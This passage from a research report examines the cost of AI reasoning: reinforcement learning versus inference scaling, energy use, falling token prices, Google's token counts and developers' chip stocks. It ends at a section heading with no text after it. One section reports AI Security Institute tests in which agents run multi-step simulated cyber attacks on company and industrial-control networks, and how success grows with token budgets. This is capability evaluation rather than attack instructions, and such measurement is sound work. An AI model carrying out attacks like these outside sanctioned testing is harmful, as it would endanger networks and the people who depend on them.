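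The limit on output length also affects the measured energy use of reasoning. Yang and Armour stopped each answer after 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on the benchmark, and marked it wrong if the model had not yet given a result. When they raised the limit, models answered more questions correctly, but energy use rose by as much as a further 6.1 times.

The tests also loaded the chips differently. According to Yang and Armour, the AI Energy Score runs one request at a time, whereas they kept each chip as full as possible, as a busy provider would. Large batches reduce the energy used per output token. The input takes the same energy with or without reasoning, so it becomes a larger share of the total and the multiplier falls. But long outputs shrink the batch, which raises the multiplier. The net effect could go either way, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between 3.7 and 30 comes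 from the load and how much from the questions and models.

Several of the comparisons are between different models, so they reflect differences in size and training as well as the effect of reasoning. For a busy provider that switches reasoning on for fairly hard questions, 3.7 is the best estimate here, but it would be far too low for a service that used to give one-line replies.

Turning reasoning on is also not always the best use of energy. In each of the three hardware classes that Yang and Armour compared, the highest-scoring model used reasoning, but a model without reasoning came within five points of it on a sixth to a quarter of the energy. In an extreme case, IBM's Granite-4.2-30b scored 77.6 with reasoning and used about 27 times as much energy as a Gemma 4 model that scored 79.5 without it.

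### o1's chart and the 10,000-fold estimate

Choosing between models in this way does not show what one model gains from reasoning for longer. OpenAI published an early answer in a chart released with o1. One panel plotted AIME accuracy against reinforcement learning compute, and the other against the compute the finished model used on each question. The points in both panels lay close to a straight line.

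The horizontal axes were logarithmic, which means that each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart has the form

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute),

where b is the number of percentage points gained for every tenfold increase. Each further point therefore costs more than the last. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes this as an exponential cost for each percentage point and notes that it makes o1's improvement hard to distinguish from brute force.

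Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), compared how quickly accuracy rises with inference compute and with reinforcement learning. By his reading, 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points for every tenfold increase. A hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%, roughly half the gain per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times as much.

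The result is sensitive to small errors in reading the chart, because the slope determines an exponent. A gain of 33 points over two tenfold increases is 16.5 points each rather than 15, which lowers the factor from 10,000 to about 4,300. Ord checked his estimate against a second OpenAI chart, which follows o1 and its successor o3 through training. In that chart, accuracy on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. By the same method, that implies a factor of about 7,400 for the climb from 20% to 80%. All three figures are in the thousands, so rounding does not affect his main point.

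His other checks are weaker. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a preprint version of the essay, Ord observes that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. Since o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning, he infers that a tenfold increase in this training is worth a threefold increase in inference. He finds the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5, which he says would be consistent with another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. But he does not know how much GPT-5 had, so that comparison cannot confirm the rule. Each new model may also have had other improvements that reduced the number of tokens it needed.

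The inference half of the argument has broader support. Ord finds about the same slope, with scores rising from 20% to 80% for 100 times more compute, in tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME and of several OpenAI models on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. He notes that other combinations of model and benchmark level off below 80% or improve more slowly.

He also uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate what the first round of reinforcement learning achieved. On his reading, the training made the model slightly better at a given number of tokens, but most of the improvement came from enabling it to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long. This estimate treats an earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the same model before reasoning training. Epoch AI, whose data he used, had cautioned that it is debatable whether reasoning training is the only difference between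 the two models.

If Ord is right, developers are running out of improvements from reinforcement learning that need little extra compute. At first it was such a small part of training that increasing it tenfold raised total training compute from perhaps 1.01 times pre-training compute to 1.1 times. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 times pre-training compute to 11 times, a factor of 5.5, and every later tenfold increase multiplies the total by nearly ten. He concludes that most further gains from reasoning training will have to come from longer reasoning.

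### Denain's reply

Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). He accepts that, for problems a model can solve at all, adding inference often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. He even thinks Ord may understate the returns to inference, because the estimates mostly leave out other methods, such as generating many answers and picking the best.

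He has doubts about the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, the slopes rest on only a few points, and scaling trends are often sensitive to details that outsiders cannot see. The objection about the axes is now weaker, since Ord reproduces a later version of the chart that gives compute in relative terms and confirms that both panels span a factor of about 100, but the other two still hold. As far as Ord knows, OpenAI has published no such training curves for other benchmarks, and other developers usually keep theirs confidential.

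Denain also argues that training has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. He cites research in which one reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much accuracy per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, a standard method. Even doubling o1's slope would make the training line as steep as the inference line and reduce the factor from 10,000 to 100. However, the research used far less compute than o1 did, so it shows only that the slope can change. OpenAI also had little reason to economise in 2024, when reinforcement learning was a small part of its training costs.

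Denain makes two further points about how much the estimate matters. Reinforcement learning can enable a model to do tasks it could not have done before with any amount of inference, and a comparison of slopes on a single exam misses that. He also argues that the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls quickly, so a high price at launch may not last.

The 10,000-fold figure is best read as describing how OpenAI trained its first reasoning models to do competition mathematics. It supports the claim that inference was the more efficient way to improve those models, but it is not enough evidence to show that reinforcement learning has since reached a limit. Settling that would require training curves from newer models.

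More recent data on inference alone show returns shrinking near the top of a benchmark. On OckBench, raising GPT-5.5 from medium to its highest effort multiplied token use by 2.8 and increased accuracy from 86% to 90%. That is about 9 points for every tenfold increase, compared with 30 on o1's chart. The estimate is imprecise because the four-point gain is only eight questions out of 200.

### Token budgets in the AI Security Institute's tests

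The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has done the most detailed work on token budgets for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Testers commonly stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens. AISI raised this limit to see how many failures happened because the agent ran out of tokens.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One involves a 32-step attack on a company network, and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical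 skill from the operator. AISI saw no plateau at the token budgets it tested.

A straight line of this kind still means diminishing returns. If a model completed 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, it should complete about 22 with a billion. The last six steps would take 900 million tokens, nine times as many as the first 16.

Newer models improved results more than larger token budgets did. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. This was a nearly sixfold increase in eighteen months, compared with a gain of at most 59% from using ten times the tokens. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, which would have taken a human expert about 6 of the estimated 14 hours for the whole exercise. On the industrial range, even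 the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of 7 steps.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports a related March 2026 experiment on shorter, self-contained tasks. AISI allowed each attempt up to 50 million tokens, and the security company Irregular separately allowed up to 1,000 turns on its own tasks. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 kept improving at higher budgets than earlier models did.

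At the 50-million-token limit, these runs cost AISI about $10 each on average and less than $60 at most. If the most expensive run used all 50 million tokens, it cost less than $1.20 per million, a small fraction of the price of output from leading models. AISI counts all tokens, and an agent rereads its earlier work at every turn, so most of the total is probably reread input at a discounted price. A tenfold increase in an agent's token budget therefore does not mean that it writes ten times as much reasoning, and these budgets are not directly comparable with the output counts in the earlier tests.

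A larger budget can also raise the cost per success, which Irregular calculates by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. At a very low budget, this cost is high because the agent almost never finishes. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. The measured costs followed this pattern on the hard tasks that AISI and Irregular examined.

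AISI says the experiment's samples were large enough to show an upward trend but too small to estimate success rates precisely. It adds that some of the gain may have come from the software around the model, which summarised earlier work so that the agent could continue beyond its context window. AISI could not measure how much the software contributed.

Later in 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the tests beyond cyber tasks. Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on two software engineering benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, performance rose by about 22% as the budget went from 1 million to 5 million. On HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

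The study also compared the fewest tokens any model used to complete a task successfully with the time a skilled person would need, across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. Tasks that take people longer needed more tokens, with a fitted exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, where 1.0 means that doubling the human time doubles the tokens. AISI gives the examples of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These imply much steeper growth than the fitted exponent, since an hour is only 60 times as long as a minute, so they are best read as loose orders of magnitude. Individual tasks also varied widely around the trend.

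If long tasks need more tokens, a fixed token budget cuts them off first, so a model's apparent ability depends on the budget. AISI measures cyber ability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend across models released over the preceding year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

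### Checkable answers and typical use

Nearly all the tests that show large gains use tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programs that must pass tests. Checkable answers make scoring easy and also help the model, because an agent that can run its own code can detect errors and try again. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when such feedback is available and does little when it is weak or absent, which would explain the HealthBench result. Much office work, such as drafting a letter or advising a customer, provides little such feedback. The slopes measured on mathematics and cyber tasks may therefore overstate what longer reasoning would add to office work, which few controlled tests cover.

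The budgets also far exceed ordinary use. *State of AI* (2026) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and found that requests in late 2025 averaged just over 5,400 tokens of input and output combined. AISI's limit of 50 million tokens is more than 9,000 times that average. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that the median output in its records fell over the year from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100, so by the end of the year at least half of the outputs were too short to contain a long chain of thought.

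Neither figure rules out heavy use of long reasoning. A median does not depend on how long the longest outputs are, so a small share of requests could still produce most of the tokens. An agent also sends many requests during one task, and an average per request does not show how many requests each task used.

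## Price records and the dispute over whether the higher cost lasts

Controlled tests measure the tokens or energy an answer takes, but customers pay in dollars, and token prices have changed while answers have grown longer. To see the combined effect, researchers collect models' posted prices over months or years and calculate what the same job would have cost on different dates. These records are public and plentiful, but a price includes the seller's profit or loss, so it only indirectly indicates how much compute an answer takes.

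### Four measures of cost

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from 7% to several hundredfold a year, partly because researchers measure different things. The price per token is what a provider charges, usually quoted per million tokens. The price per task is that price multiplied by the number of tokens a model uses on the task. Fixed-capability cost is the lowest price per task among the models that reach a given score. The cost of running the newest model is the price per task of whichever model is best at the time.

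In this invented example, the price per token falls while the cost of running the newest model rises:

| Model | Score | Price per million tokens | Tokens per task | Price per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, year one | 50% | $20 | 1,000 | 2 cents |
| Best model, year two | 80% | $10 | 20,000 | 20 cents |
| Small model, year two | 50% | $1 | 2,000 | 0.2 cents |

The best model's price per token has halved, but the cost of running the newest model has risen tenfold, from 2 cents to 20 cents. The cost of a 50% score has fallen tenfold, from 2 cents to 0.2 cents, so buyers who are satisfied with last year's quality now pay less.

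None of these figures accounts for failed attempts. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes a measure called cost-of-pass, which corresponds to the cost per success in Irregular's cyber tests. In the example, a correct answer from the best model costs 4 cents in year one (2 cents ÷ 50%) and 25 cents in year two (20 cents ÷ 80%). The calculation assumes that retries are independent and that the buyer can recognise a correct answer.

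### Ord's case for a lasting cost

Ord expects most further gains to come from longer reasoning, partly because he estimates that the returns to reinforcement learning are low. Each such gain would then make every use more expensive.

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) looks for this effect in METR's data on software tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord divided the cost of running a model on a task of that length by the number of hours a person would need, which gives an hourly rate comparable to a wage.

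Ord took his figures from a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with spending on tokens. Human engineers cost about $120 an hour at best, and their cost rises roughly in proportion to the length of the task. The models' curves flatten out, so each model has what Ord calls a sweet spot, where its hourly rate is lowest. At higher spending, it reaches a saturation point, which he sets where 10% more spending lengthens the time horizon by only 1%.

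The sweet spots ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Longer tasks cost far more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Each of GPT-5's attempts at a two-hour task therefore costs $240. Since half fail, a success costs about $480, twice the human price.

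Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord infers that practical use of agents will increasingly lag METR's headline trend. He calls the evidence moderate, but the chart covers only some models, and he did not plot hourly rates against release dates. METR also appears to have estimated prices for the OpenAI models based on o1, so the true costs could be several times lower. A threefold error would bring GPT-5's rate on two-hour tasks down to $40 an hour.

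A larger dataset also shows costs rising at the frontier. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a mock version of AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems. The cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Each benchmark's trend is based on only five to seven record-holders, so the rates are rough. Across all models, the cost of a benchmark run stayed flat or rose. Running SWE-bench Verified on some models cost thousands of dollars.

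In the same data, higher spending seems to account for much of the progress on GPQA Diamond, where scores improved about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the run fixed. Spending mattered much less on the other two benchmarks, where record scores rose only 12% to 14% faster than the cost-adjusted trend. Ord's account therefore fits the science questions better than the mathematics or software problems.

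### Denain's case for a temporary one

Denain, writing for Epoch AI, accepts that a new capability can be expensive at first. But he objects that Ord's analysis of agents covers only models that were state of the art when they came out. It leaves out the cheaper models that later do the same work.

His main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at high reasoning effort needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the almost ninefold drop in tokens cut the cost roughly threefold over eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year. The price per token rose while the cost of the task fell, the reverse of what happened with the best models in the invented example.

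Denain estimates that the cost of a given task generally falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. If a task costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it, two years later it would cost $500 at the tenfold rate or $2,000 at the fivefold rate.

Several kinds of improvement lower the cost. Better training lets a small model match an older, larger one, which reduces the compute for each token. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate good chains of thought written by a strong model. Developers can also train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Better serving methods, such as speculative decoding and compressed KV caches, let the same chips generate more tokens.

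The average dollar spent on AI chips has also bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, but the gains were uneven. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation grew to more than half of new spending.

Gundlach and colleagues try to separate these causes. They first look at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep profit margins thin. They then divide out the fall in hardware costs. What remains is progress in algorithms, which they define broadly enough to include smaller models, distillation and better training data. They treat the gap between open-weight and other models as a sign of shrinking margins. For GPQA Diamond, their figures give

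3.22 (algorithms) × 1.43 (hardware) × 1.15 (margins) ≈ 5.3-fold a year.

On the mock AIME, the algorithm and hardware factors are almost the same, but the margin factor is about 2.5, and the total is 11.7. Competition may therefore explain much of the faster fall in prices for mathematics.

The factor for algorithms depends heavily on which models are included. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. This is reasonable for a buyer who always picks the best deal, but it also selects the models that brought improvements. Before the hardware adjustment, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year among all open-weight models, and the margin of error includes a price increase. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the 3.22 figure in a model of AI progress. It notes that the figure is much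 lower than other measures of efficiency progress, but gives it half the weight in a pooled estimate.

Denain thinks the decline may slow. Models below some size may be unable to do general work as agents, however well a developer distils them. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

### The price series compared

An earlier series from Epoch AI tracks the price per token of models that reach a fixed score. For example, GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in late 2021, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored higher on the knowledge test MMLU, cost $2 in March 2023. Across six benchmarks, prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and the price of GPT-4's score on a set of science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls came in the most recent year of data, so Epoch AI is less sure that they will persist. The series does not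 count the tokens a model uses, so it overstates the saving when newer models write more. Gundlach and colleagues count those tokens, which is one reason they find slower falls.

Emberson and Roodman also count tokens in *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026). According to Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), they use the lowest price for reaching each level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. They find that this price has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, a rate that Epoch AI repeated in a September 2026 article.

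Ruiloba Portilla reports a much faster price decline, a median of 73-fold a year. He wrote the study as a fellow with the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but the estimate is not an official MIRI figure. He calculated the cost of running Artificial Analysis's index of benchmarks on the cheapest model above each of several score thresholds. Weighting the thresholds by statistical precision raised the rate to about 32,000-fold, because one threshold's starting point was o1, an exceptionally expensive model. Without that threshold, the weighted rate was 27-fold.

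Zhu's own index falls much more slowly. He collected 21,024 posted prices and estimated each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks. He then used a regression to separate the effect of capability on price from the change over time. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. When he followed only the posted prices of the same models from month to month, the fall was 7%. The difference comes from new models, which launch at prices similar to those of older ones but are more capable.

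| Source | What it follows | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold fall |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Cost of running an index at a fixed score | 73-fold fall (median) |
| Epoch AI | Cheapest route to a given performance | 13-fold fall |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold fall |
| Zhu | Average list price per token at constant quality | 1.7-fold fall |
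| Zhu | List price per token of the same models | 1.07-fold fall |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run on the record-holder | 3- to 18-fold rise |

Part of the spread comes from how difficult the chosen score is to reach. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price for the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025, a modest standard by 2026, and found that its price fell about 1.6-fold a year. These last two rates are close, although one is based on the price of a benchmark run and the other on the price of a token. The very fast declines were mostly for capabilities that were new and expensive when the series began.

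Zhu's result also depends on the time window. New models that entered his data in February and September 2025 account for half of the decline, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Starting one month later lowers the yearly fall from 40% to 35%. Adding August 2026 raises it to 52%, which was the headline result of the paper's first version. Zhu dropped that month because he had taken its prices from live web pages and all the earlier ones from archived copies. The median price change was zero among the 203 models with prices in both July and August.

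Zhu also withdrew the first version's result for the price per task. Artificial Analysis had measured the models' token use only once, in the summer of 2026, so he had to apply those counts to every earlier month. In the revised paper, his data are consistent with either a rise or a fall in the price of a completed task. They cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so he cannot use them to test the 13-fold rate.

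His averages give every model listing equal weight, however many people use it. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, a simpler version of the index fell about 7-fold over the year with equal weights and about 21-fold when he weighted each model by its share of tokens. Buyers on that one marketplace may have seen prices fall much faster than the market-wide average.

### o3 and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles

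The largest drop in cost per task is on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, by a factor of about 5,800. In December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its high-compute setting, according to Gundlach and colleagues, who cite a post by the benchmark's creator, François Chollet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, scored 98% at $0.52 per task.

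This comparison is a poor measure of the general rate. The o3 run was close to brute force, with 1,024 attempts at each puzzle for a score of 87.5% on a semi-private set, according to Chollet's post. OpenAI had not yet put o3 on sale, so $3,000 was not a price that any customer paid. The test sets may also differ, because Chollet reported results on both semi-private and public puzzles, and Gundlach and colleagues do not specify which their figure covers. OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on some of the benchmark's public puzzles, and by 2026 other developers had had more than a year to train on similar ones. The comparison does show that a very expensive first success can become cheap quickly, at least on short puzzles with checkable answers.

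### Contamination, subsidies and margins

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include benchmark questions or close copies of them. A small model trained on the answers can pass a threshold it would otherwise miss, which makes the capability look cheaper than it is. Denain considers Epoch AI's older price series unusually vulnerable to this.

Ten benchmarks link older and newer models on Zhu's capability scale. He could check nine of them, and six behaved differently for models released in different years, which is consistent with contamination but could have other causes. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the distances between them, and therefore the estimate of how much extra capability adds to a model's price. In the version of his index that falls fastest, the yearly decline shrank from 59% to 32%. In his preferred version, it shrank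 from 40% to 29%, but the uncertainty is too large to establish that these two rates differ.

Prices can also change while the compute required stays the same. If a provider accepts a lower margin or sells at a loss to win customers, its price falls but it needs just as many chips. If investors stop covering the loss, or chips become scarce, the price can rise again. Most of these studies use list prices, which leave out negotiated discounts and lower rates for batch jobs. Zhu points out that buyers' actual costs fell faster than his index if discounts grew, and more slowly if discounts shrank.

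Gundlach and colleagues use the lowest price from any provider and leave out free offers, which they regard as promotions. They also exclude some price increases, because these usually happened when a cheap provider stopped hosting an old model. This suits a study of technical progress, but a customer who still depended on the old model would have had to pay more.

### Where Ord and Denain disagree

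Denain and Ord can both be right, because much of the dispute comes from measuring costs for different buyers. Denain describes buyers who need roughly the same ability every year, such as a company that uses AI to sort customer emails. Its costs fall because it can switch to cheaper models. A research group that always wants the best model for mathematics is the kind of buyer Ord describes, and it has to pay the launch price of each new model.

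They even agree that affordable use lags behind the first demonstration. The length of the lag depends on how fast fixed-capability cost falls:

years of waiting = log(launch cost ÷ affordable cost) ÷ log(yearly factor of decline).

A capability that is ten times too expensive at launch would become affordable in 12 to 17 months at Denain's rates. At Zhu's 1.7-fold rate, it would take about four and a half years, but his figure is for average token prices and is too pessimistic for a buyer who looks for the cheapest model.

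The lag grows if each new capability costs more at launch than the last. Suppose launch costs triple every year, the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range, while the cost of any fixed capability falls tenfold a year. A buyer with a constant budget would wait about six months longer for each year's best capability than for the previous year's. Ord would then be right that practical use falls further behind the frontier, as would Denain that each capability soon becomes cheap.

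They mainly disagree about whether fast declines will continue for the long agent tasks that Ord has in mind. Most of the evidence comes from short benchmark questions, on which distilled models do well. METR notes that a fixed score captures progress fully only if new models reduce the cost of the same tasks by the same proportion at every level of difficulty. It quotes McFadyen and colleagues (2026), who found that newer generations improved mainly in reliability and the range of tasks they could do, and less in efficiency. A task that no older model could do has no earlier price, so researchers need months of records after the first success before they can estimate how fast its cost falls.

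Denain's 5- to 10-fold range is a reasonable estimate for short, checkable tasks between 2024 and 2025, and it makes the higher cost unlikely to be permanent for those tasks. It is much less reliable as a forecast for 2027 or for week-long software projects. Ord's evidence that the newest models cost more to run is fairly good, but his claim that they cost more per hour of human work replaced still rests on one chart with uncertain prices.

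## Usage and company records of how much compute goes to inference

Prices show what an answer costs but not how many answers people buy. Evidence on volume comes mostly from the token counts companies announce, the electricity and money they spend on computing, and the financial statements they publish before going public. Unlike benchmark runs, these records cover real customers, but almost none separate reasoning from the rest of a model's input and output.

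### Google's token counts

Google has published the most figures. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), an announcement from its developer conference in May, gives a total of over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across the company's products, or about 1.2 billion tokens per second. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* gives that lower figure for the second half of 2025.

More recent updates cover only Google's APIs, which let other companies' software use its models. The series starts with Expansión's *Alphabet supera los 100,000 mdd en un solo trimestre por primera vez* (2025), which covers Google's results for the third quarter of 2025. The latest figure is in ETV Bharat's *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026), on the results published a year later. iDNES.cz's *Alphabet ve druhém čtvrtletí téměř zečtyřnásobil zisk, tržby překonaly odhady* quotes an analyst who gave the July 2026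 figure without specifying what it covers, but the figure fits the API series.

| Date | Coverage | Tokens as reported | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | All products | 9.7 trillion a month | 4 million |
| May 2025 | All products | 480 trillion a month | 180 million |
| Later in 2025 | All products | 1.3 quadrillion a month | 490 million |
| May 2026 | All products | 3.2 quadrillion a month | 1.2 billion |
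| October 2025 | APIs | 7 billion a minute | 120 million |
| May 2026 | APIs | 19 billion a minute | 320 million |
| July 2026 | Probably APIs | 22 billion a minute | 370 million |
| October 2026 | APIs | 32 billion a minute | 530 million |

Google's traffic across all products grew almost 50-fold in the year to May 2025 and 6.7-fold in the year to May 2026. Its API traffic grew about 4.6-fold in the year to October 2026, which Google rounded to fourfold. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Google's traffic was growing around tenfold a year, faster than the 6.7-fold growth between Google's May 2025 and May 2026 totals.

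The number of people using Google's models has grown much more slowly. The Gemini app had over 650 million monthly users in October 2025, according to Expansión, and had reached 1 billion a year later, according to ETV Bharat. App users and companies that pay for the API are different groups, so dividing one series by the other would be meaningless. Still, app users rose 50% while API tokens rose more than fourfold, which suggests that much of the growth comes from heavier use. Longer chains of thought could be part of the reason, as could agents that send dozens of requests for one task or search summaries that appear without a user requesting them.

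### World traffic and heavy users

The only worldwide estimate here comes from Exponential View, a technology newsletter. Epoch AI cites its figure of 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter across all providers, which is around 5 billion per second, or four times Google's traffic in May 2026. Epoch AI reports that this total was also growing about tenfold a year. The estimate dates from May 2026 or earlier. It is much less reliable than Google's count of its own traffic because it comes from outside the companies.

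Company reports show how much a heavy user can consume. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 700 million each. Epoch AI estimates that this amounts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day, assuming 25 input tokens for every output token, a typical ratio for programming agents. Meta's total is about 2% of what Google processed in a month for all its users.

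Apple reportedly allows some of its software engineers to spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Including the cost of the required input, that would buy about 5 million output tokens at Claude Opus 4.7's prices or about 25 million at Kimi K2.6's. Actual use may be far lower, since $300 is a limit. A dollar budget is also a poor measure of token use, as the fivefold difference between these estimates shows.

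Epoch AI applied these rates to the roughly 14 million software engineers who may use AI every day, and estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. The top of that range assumes that every engineer spends Apple's maximum on Kimi K2.6, so it better describes the heaviest plausible use than current use.

OpenRouter's study of 100 trillion tokens gives a better idea of ordinary requests. Epoch AI draws on it for an average of about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens per request, and about 25,000 input tokens for programming agents. Output, including any reasoning, is therefore only about 12% of the tokens in an average request. The study's own overall average is somewhat lower, at just over 5,400 tokens for input and output combined. OpenRouter's customers are largely developers choosing between many companies' models, so their requests may not resemble those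 of people using ChatGPT or Google Search.

### What a token total mixes together

Epoch AI thinks Google's token total very likely includes both input and output, so the same growth in the total can require very different amounts of hardware. Suppose each request to a service has 8,000 input tokens and gets a 1,000-token reply. If the model starts writing an 8,000-token chain of thought, or if customers attach a second 8,000-token document, each request grows from 9,000 tokens to 17,000, and the service would announce 89% growth. With the chain of thought, the model writes nine times as much text, while the second document adds only input. Chips spend much more time on each token in decode than in prefill, so the chain of thought would need far more hardware than the document.

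Epoch AI estimates that about 130 million of Google's 1.2 billion tokens per second are output, assuming 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens. If that ratio is right, at most about 130 million tokens per second are reasoning tokens. But the ratio may not fit Google, because it is a common setting for hardware benchmarks and close to OpenRouter's average, while many of Google's requests are probably short search queries.

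Token totals also count tokens from small and large models equally. Kimi K2.6 uses about 32 billion parameters for each token. A model that uses 3.2 billion needs a tenth of the arithmetic per token, excluding attention. If Google switched its search summaries from a model of the larger size to one of the smaller size and generated five times as many, the token count for summaries would rise fivefold while the arithmetic on parameters halved.

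The Decoder argues that Google's totals mostly reflect computing effort and are a weak measure of real usage or practical value. It notes that the monthly figure more than doubled between Google's announcements of May and June 2025, from 480 to 980 trillion tokens. The criticism is fair about usage, since the number of people using Google's products is unlikely to have doubled that quickly. But the totals are also a poor measure of computing effort, because they mix input with output and small models with large ones.

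To measure the demand caused by reasoning, researchers would need each model's output token counts, split into chains of thought and final replies. Companies that bill customers for hidden reasoning must already have these counts. Growth in total tokens is evidence that people are using AI models more, but without the separate counts, researchers cannot tell how much of the growth comes from longer reasoning.

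### How many chips the leading developers use

A developer's stock of chips limits how much computing it can do, whatever mix of tokens it processes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the total computing power that five American developers each used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, on both owned and rented chips.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100e | 90% range, H100e |
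|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

To obtain the ranges, Epoch AI assigns a probability distribution to each uncertain input, draws many random combinations, and reports the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results. Its *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges that choosing the distributions involves some guesswork. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide mainly because their parent companies also use chips for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers, and do not publish how many chips go to each use.

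OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over several years. Its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power at the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW a year later, and it estimated 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100e, a 17-fold increase in two years. Computing capacity grew faster than power, roughly quadrupling each year while power roughly tripled, because newer chips do more operations per watt.

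### Converting gigawatts to chips

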